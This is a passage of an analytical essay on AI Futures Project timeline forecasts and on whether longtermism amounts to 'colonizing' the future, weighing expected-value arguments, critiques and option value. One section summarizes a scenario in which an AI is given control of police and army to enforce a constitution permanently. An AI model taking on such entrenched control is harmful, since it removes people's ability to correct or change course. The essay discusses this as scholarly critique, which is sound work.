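Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which is close to 2 to the power of 0.8.

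They then estimated when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A straight-line extension of the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extrapolating from workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

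The forecasters are close to the industry they study. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author of the group's first scenario, project founder Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before publicly breaking with the company in 2024. Eli Lifland ranked first in a forecasting program at RAND, a research institute. Sardar would find this kind of circle familiar, and its members may well share blind spots.

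But a forecast's origin and influence do not make it false. The 17 men in Coates and Jarratt's book could all have been right. A public, dated probability also lets outsiders check a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50 percent chance and a skeptic gives it 5 percent. If it happens, the result favors the forecaster by ten to one, but if it doesn't, the result favors the skeptic by only about two to one (95 to 50). A single miss would therefore be weak evidence against the AI Futures Project, and a fair judgment needs a series of forecasts.

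The AI Futures Project has been building up a series of forecasts, and has revised its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates but acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in their original method. In November the group admitted that even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration it now inferred, and asked readers to correct any mistakes.

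The AI Futures Project has also publicly graded its predictions for 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called their original scenario, *AI 2027*, one of many possible futures and planned prizes for the best alternatives. This is much more open than the closed circle of experts that Sardar described. Outsiders are still at a disadvantage, because much of the best evidence about the pace of research is held inside AI companies.

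The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which sets aside an important choice. If governments imposed a long pause, the forecast would no longer apply, but it would not have been wrong, and people could argue about what counted as substantial. Yet the main recommendation from Lifland and colleagues is the slower future that Barkett found missing from the company essays. They urge companies to pause or slow development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

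The forecasters leave out the question of what AI is for. Their milestone for AI research depends on what an AI company would prefer as an employer, and their summary mentions China as a country that would probably be able to steal the training recipe. People elsewhere could accept every probability and still want to argue about AI's purpose, because a date can't settle that question.

It is too early to say who will act on the forecast, and its influence is hard to separate from that of METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described many people revising their expectations after that report. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause, while many others remained skeptical. An official who believes that the fast beat the slow could treat the forecast's dates as a reason to spend more. Either a pause or more spending would depend mainly on decisions by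 a few companies and the governments of the United States and China. Most of the world's people live in neither country, so Sardar's complaint about exclusion applies more strongly to those decisions than to the forecast, which anyone can dispute.

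## Does longtermism colonize the future?

AI forecasters mostly look years or decades ahead, but longtermists reason about what may happen over millions of years. The philosopher William MacAskill bases longtermism on three premises: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and people today can make their lives go better. Critics often start with the second premise, but the charge of colonization depends at least as much on the third, because anyone who can improve future people's lives has power over them.

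### How the numbers work

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future lives by multiplying the number of centuries civilization lasts by the number of lives in each. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, as mammal species roughly do, there would be 10⁴ centuries with 10¹⁰ lives in each, or 10¹⁴ lives (a hundred trillion). If people spread across the Milky Way, there could be 10¹¹ centuries with 10²⁵ lives in each, or 10³⁶ lives. The largest estimate, 10⁴⁵, also assumes conscious software. Digital minds could live in more kinds of places and use energy more efficiently, so the galaxy would have room for 10³⁴ of them per century.

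Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴, not 10⁴⁵, as their main estimate of the expected number of future lives, and they also test their argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. An expected number is an average weighted by probability, so a small chance of a very large future population can dominate it. For example, assigning a one in 10,000 chance to biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the average.

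Greaves and MacAskill then compare what $100 buys. Bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1 percent of those catastrophes. That spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, or 10⁻¹² per $100. On these assumptions, $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives if 10²⁴ future lives are at stake, or a hundred lives if 10¹⁴ are.

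If humanity stays on Earth, AI is the only one of Greaves and MacAskill's examples that saves more lives per dollar than bednets. On the 10¹⁴ estimate, $100 saves about 0.02 lives if spent on preparing for pandemics and 0.00003 if spent on finding asteroids. Yet Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge having no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figure. A strong longtermist who sets aside space travel and digital minds therefore relies on the least certain number in the paper, although that number would have to be 4,000 times too high for bednets to save more lives per dollar.

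Nick Bostrom, whose work on existential risk inspired much of longtermism, made a more extreme claim in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He wrote that reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. He started from 10⁵² possible lives, mostly simulated on computers, and gave that figure a 1 percent chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰. Multiplying by the reduction in risk, 10⁻²⁰, gives 10³⁰ lives. That is ten billion times larger than the answer he printed, which works out to 10²⁰. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because either number is far larger than the good a donor could do in any other way.

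Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes a more modest version, in which Bostrom leaves out space and software minds. Bostrom multiplies 10¹⁶ lives by a millionth of a percentage point and gets 10⁸, or a hundred million lives. Thorstad argues that such estimates are inflated, partly because humanity has to survive later dangers as well as present ones. If the chance of extinction were 1 percent in every century, humanity would last about another hundred centuries on average. At 10¹⁰ lives per century, that is only 10¹² lives. For the total to approach 10³⁶, the risk would have to fall almost to zero and stay there.

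Longtermists therefore need some effects of present actions to last. Greaves and MacAskill look for "persistent states", conditions that tend to continue for a very long time once the world enters them, such as extinction or rule by a superintelligent AI. The charge that longtermists colonize the future depends on the same assumption. If the effects of longtermists' work fade within a few centuries, they will have wasted money, but nobody in the distant future will have to live under their plans.

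### Settling space and colonizing time

Longtermists also discuss the literal colonization of other planets, and critics sometimes conflate this with colonizing the future. Settling space doesn't require controlling later generations, since a civilization could spread across the galaxy and still leave each generation free to change its laws. A government could also bind its descendants for a million years without leaving Earth. As far as anyone knows, other planets are uninhabited, so settling them would not displace anyone.

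The two overlap when someone claims resources in space before others can. In *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill warns that a country or company could seize resources elsewhere in the solar system and gain about a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth. It could then dominate everyone else without using force. *Carving up the future*, a post on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, where longtermism developed, compares the deals that powerful groups might strike over such resources to the 1494 treaty in which Spain and Portugal divided the Americas between them. They signed it within fifteen months of Columbus's return, with no maps and only the accounts of one voyage to go on.

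### A future that outweighs the past

Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, uses "colonization" only for space but makes a closely related argument about time. People who believed in progress used the past as evidence for it and saw the present as one stage in a long process. In Kessler's account, longtermists give the future so much weight that they judge the past and present by it. They think the present matters because people now could secure or ruin that future, and they hardly value the past.

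Kessler's best evidence is a passage from the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, a longtermist philosopher. Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries are more productive and innovative. Kessler adds, citing the philosopher Alice Crary, that the people who lose from such priorities are often indigenous or racialized groups made vulnerable by earlier injustice. This connects the argument to actual colonialism, because the descendants of people whom colonizers robbed would again get the lowest priority.

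Beckstead was ranking the side effects of saving people, not the worth of the people saved, but following the ranking would still direct money away from the poor. Kessler's evidence from Bostrom is less reliable. Kessler applies Bostrom's phrase "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" to the Holocaust and the Atlantic slave trade, but *Dreaming in millennia* (2026), by the historian Wenzlhuemer, gives Bostrom's examples as the two world wars, AIDS and Chernobyl. The phrase is still harsh when applied to those events.

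Kessler is right that longtermist calculations leave out debts for past wrongs. Someone who only adds up future welfare will care about an old theft only insofar as it affects what would help people now. But the same is true of a donor who calculates the next year's benefits and gives everything to bednets, so the objection applies to any view that judges actions by their results alone, however distant those results are.

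Kessler wants historians to resist this way of thinking by recovering what it discards. One subject Kessler suggests is the Codrington Plantation in Barbados, where enslaved people produced wealth that went to All Souls College, Oxford. Derek Parfit, whose philosophy longtermists build on, later worked at the college. Such research could help explain why people in Oxford have the money and leisure to think about the year one million, but it would not show how to divide a budget between fighting malaria and preventing asteroid impacts.

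### The industry that funds the philosophy

Kemper (2024), in *Deep Time and Microtime*, blames the technology industry for narrowing the future and longtermists for making this look respectable. Kemper too uses "colonization" only for outer space. The material part of the argument is that digital systems work in fractions of a second but consume mined metals that took billions of years to form. Engineers drilled through the Allegheny Mountains to lay a fiber-optic cable that would save traders 1.3 milliseconds between Chicago and New York. The mental part is that companies use software to anticipate what people want and keep them consuming, which Kemper thinks weakens people's ability to care about anything that changes slowly, including the state of the planet.

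Kemper uses the Clock of the Long Now, a planned timepiece meant to run for millennia, as an emblem of this arrangement. Jeff Bezos, who made his fortune from one-click shopping and same-day delivery, gave the project $42 million. Kemper argues that longtermists allow such donors to appear farsighted by giving climate change and resource depletion low priority, on the grounds that neither is likely to kill everyone.

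A mine does leave later people with less ore and more waste, which fairly literally takes something from them. The claim about respectability has much less support. Kemper shows that rich technologists fund longtermist work, but not that anyone tolerates mines or addictive software because of it. Kemper also says longtermists see anything that stalls technological development as an obstacle to their moral duty. That is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's essay for Forethought, which proposes slowing the development of superintelligence and delaying space settlement. A better criticism is that MacAskill worried about values AI might make permanent but did not consider the industry's existing business model, which could also be hard to get rid of.

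### The argument from consent

The critic who does apply the word to time is a longtermist. The author of the forum post *A dilemma on longtermist planning*, who has no training in philosophy and offers the argument tentatively, fears that even successful longtermism could amount to "temporal colonisation". The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Longtermists try to shape events much further ahead than most people, whose concern fades within their grandchildren's lifetimes.
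2. People alive today can lock in some changes.
3. When the far future arrives, most people living in it will care mainly about their own lives and near future, and the locked-in changes may conflict with what they want.
4. Longtermists can choose to give up influence over the near future, but the people they affect cannot choose whether to inherit the results.
5. It is unjust to use that kind of power over people without their agreement, even if it leaves them better off.

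If all five are true, a longtermist could do exactly the good they intended and still wrong the people they helped.

The post supports the fifth premise mainly with an analogy. European colonists saw North America as a vast and desirable resource, and people who wanted it for different ends could not stop them from taking it. The post argues that a longtermist is in the same position, and also believes that the takeover would be good for the people who lose what they care about. Telling those people in advance would not help, because a warning does not give them the power to refuse. Columbus could have announced the conquest, handed out a few rifles, warned people about smallpox and waited two hundred years, and the conquest would still have been wrong.

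The author also applies the argument to people alive now. If powerful AI soon makes it possible to permanently set the course of events, friends and relatives of today's longtermists will live with the result, and most of them do not know that the decision is coming.

*Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, an essay on the same site, makes a similar case without the metaphor. If people in the nineteenth century had been able to lock in their values, they might have made their gender roles and colonial hierarchies permanent and thought of it as a gift. Wenzlhuemer likewise objects that longtermists presume to know what will make a good life thousands of years from now.

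### Can neglect colonize?

Roman Krznaric uses the same metaphor against people who think too little about the future. In *The Good Ancestor* (2020), he argues that rich societies treat the future as *tempus nullius*, or "nobody's time". He modeled the phrase on *terra nullius*, "nobody's land", the doctrine by which Britain claimed Australia as though its Aboriginal peoples did not own it. He says people today dump ecological damage, nuclear waste, technological risk and debt on the future as if nobody will be alive then.

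On this view, longtermists are among the few who have noticed future people at all. But colonial powers did harm both by ignoring people and by governing them, supposedly for their own good, and avoiding the first harm does not excuse the second. Krznaric wants more people involved in long-term decisions. He admires a Japanese method called Future Design, in which some residents of a town put on ceremonial robes and imagine themselves as its residents in 2060. They tend to propose more ambitious plans than residents who speak for the present. The method gives future people an advocate but not a veto, since the participants are still present-day residents guessing what future people would want.

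### What would make a plan colonial?

Every plan with lasting effects affects people who cannot consent to it, and so does the absence of a plan. For example, a city's decision whether to build a sewer affects its residents a century later. The dilemma post concedes that avoiding every trace of colonialism would mean giving up planning almost entirely. Lack of consent therefore cannot be enough to make a plan colonial.

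An exchange between two American founders suggests that it also matters whether later people can undo a change. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that a generation may take on debts mainly for the benefit of later ones, and that people who leave an old law in force tacitly accept it. That is a good answer only if they could have repealed the law, because otherwise leaving it in force doesn't show that they accept it. The fifth premise is therefore much more plausible for changes that later people cannot undo than for sewers, debts and ordinary laws.

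Another reply is that future people do not exist yet, so they have nothing to lose. Colonizers took land, broke up governments and killed people who already had lives and plans of their own. Parfit also raised the non-identity problem. Large decisions change who has children with whom and when, so a different policy would eventually produce different people. Those living under a locked-in constitution could hardly complain that it had made them worse off, since without it they would never have existed.

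This reply weakens the analogy considerably, because much of the horror of the conquest of the Americas lies in killing and theft, and the post applies the analogy to a case that may involve neither. But the analogy keeps some force. A child born in a colony a hundred years after the conquest has also lost nothing they once held, and may owe their existence to the conquest, yet the colonial government rules them without their say. Future people could suffer that wrong once they exist. The reply also doesn't address people alive today who will have to live with decisions about AI.

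Longtermists can also answer that future people will have no options if humanity goes extinct. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had found over 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide, at a cost of $71 million. The survey gives later people a better chance of existing without prescribing how they live, so it is very hard to see as colonial. Other ways of preventing extinction are more intrusive. Bostrom has argued that civilization might need extensive surveillance to survive some future technologies, and a surveillance system could long outlast the danger.

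The definition of existential risk is also a problem, because it covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. If later people freely chose to stay on Earth in modest numbers, a longtermist who counts lives would have to say that they had given up nearly all of that potential, since 10¹⁴ lives is a tiny fraction of 10³⁶. The longtermist would then have a reason to prevent their choice, which is the situation described in the consent argument.

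### Keeping options open

The dilemma post's remedy is for longtermists to put option value first, protecting later people's ability to choose before pursuing any improvement of their own. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* compares this to gardening rather than architecture, because gardening leaves room for growth that nobody planned.

Several longtermist philosophers hold a similar view. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, Stein writes that MacAskill compares the present to molten glass that people should keep fluid, and opposes locking in today's values. In another essay for Forethought, MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state of society from which people could reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He expects any utopia designed today to look abhorrent to wiser descendants.

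Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AI could preserve a set of values for millions of years or more. MacAskill describes how this might happen in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his scenario, a dominant government trains an AI whose goal is to enforce a particular constitution, and gives it control of the police and the army. The government stores copies of the AI in many places in case somebody destroys one, and occasionally reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted.

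To keep the future open to change, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. He cites Intelsat, the international satellite project, whose members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. Unlike a warning, a renewal date gives most adults a real chance to refuse, but it works only if no one has gained enough power to ignore it.

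Some of MacAskill's other proposals involve more steering. One is for the United States to build a lead in AI so that it can slow down at the critical moment without falling behind, possibly with China's agreement in return for a share of the benefits. MacAskill recognizes that this could concentrate power, and he prefers versions that spread it among companies or allied democracies. Sardar would still ask what say anyone in Lagos or Jakarta has in such an agreement.

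Preserving option value also seems to rule out ending anything for good. The dilemma post gives tuberculosis and battery farming as things to be rid of forever, and raises the worry that keeping every option open means keeping atrocities available. Part of this worry goes away if we distinguish stopping an evil from making its return impossible. Health workers eradicated smallpox, but two laboratories still hold the virus. A parliament can ban battery cages, and a later parliament can repeal the ban. Making a ban permanent makes a difference only if later people would want to lift it, and in that case it overrides them.

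Some permanent prohibitions protect choice. *Carving up the future* proposes ruling out immortal sadistic dictators, which would take one option away from a single person and leave everyone else with more. So a person who values options can consistently forbid choices that would destroy other people's options. Battery farming is a harder case because a permanent ban would protect the hens' options by restricting the farmers', and people disagree about whether hens count. Applying the principle requires first deciding whose options matter, and locking in that decision imposes a value like any other.

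The principle also doesn't specify when to stop waiting. In a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a Long Reflection, a period in which humanity, once safe from extinction, decides what it wants before acting on a cosmic scale. The dilemma post raises the concern that a strict rule of preserving options would make this reflection last forever. Also, while humanity deliberates, somebody has to stop every government and company from settling space or fixing its own values in place, and whoever could enforce that for centuries would already hold the kind of power that the Long Reflection is supposed to postpone.
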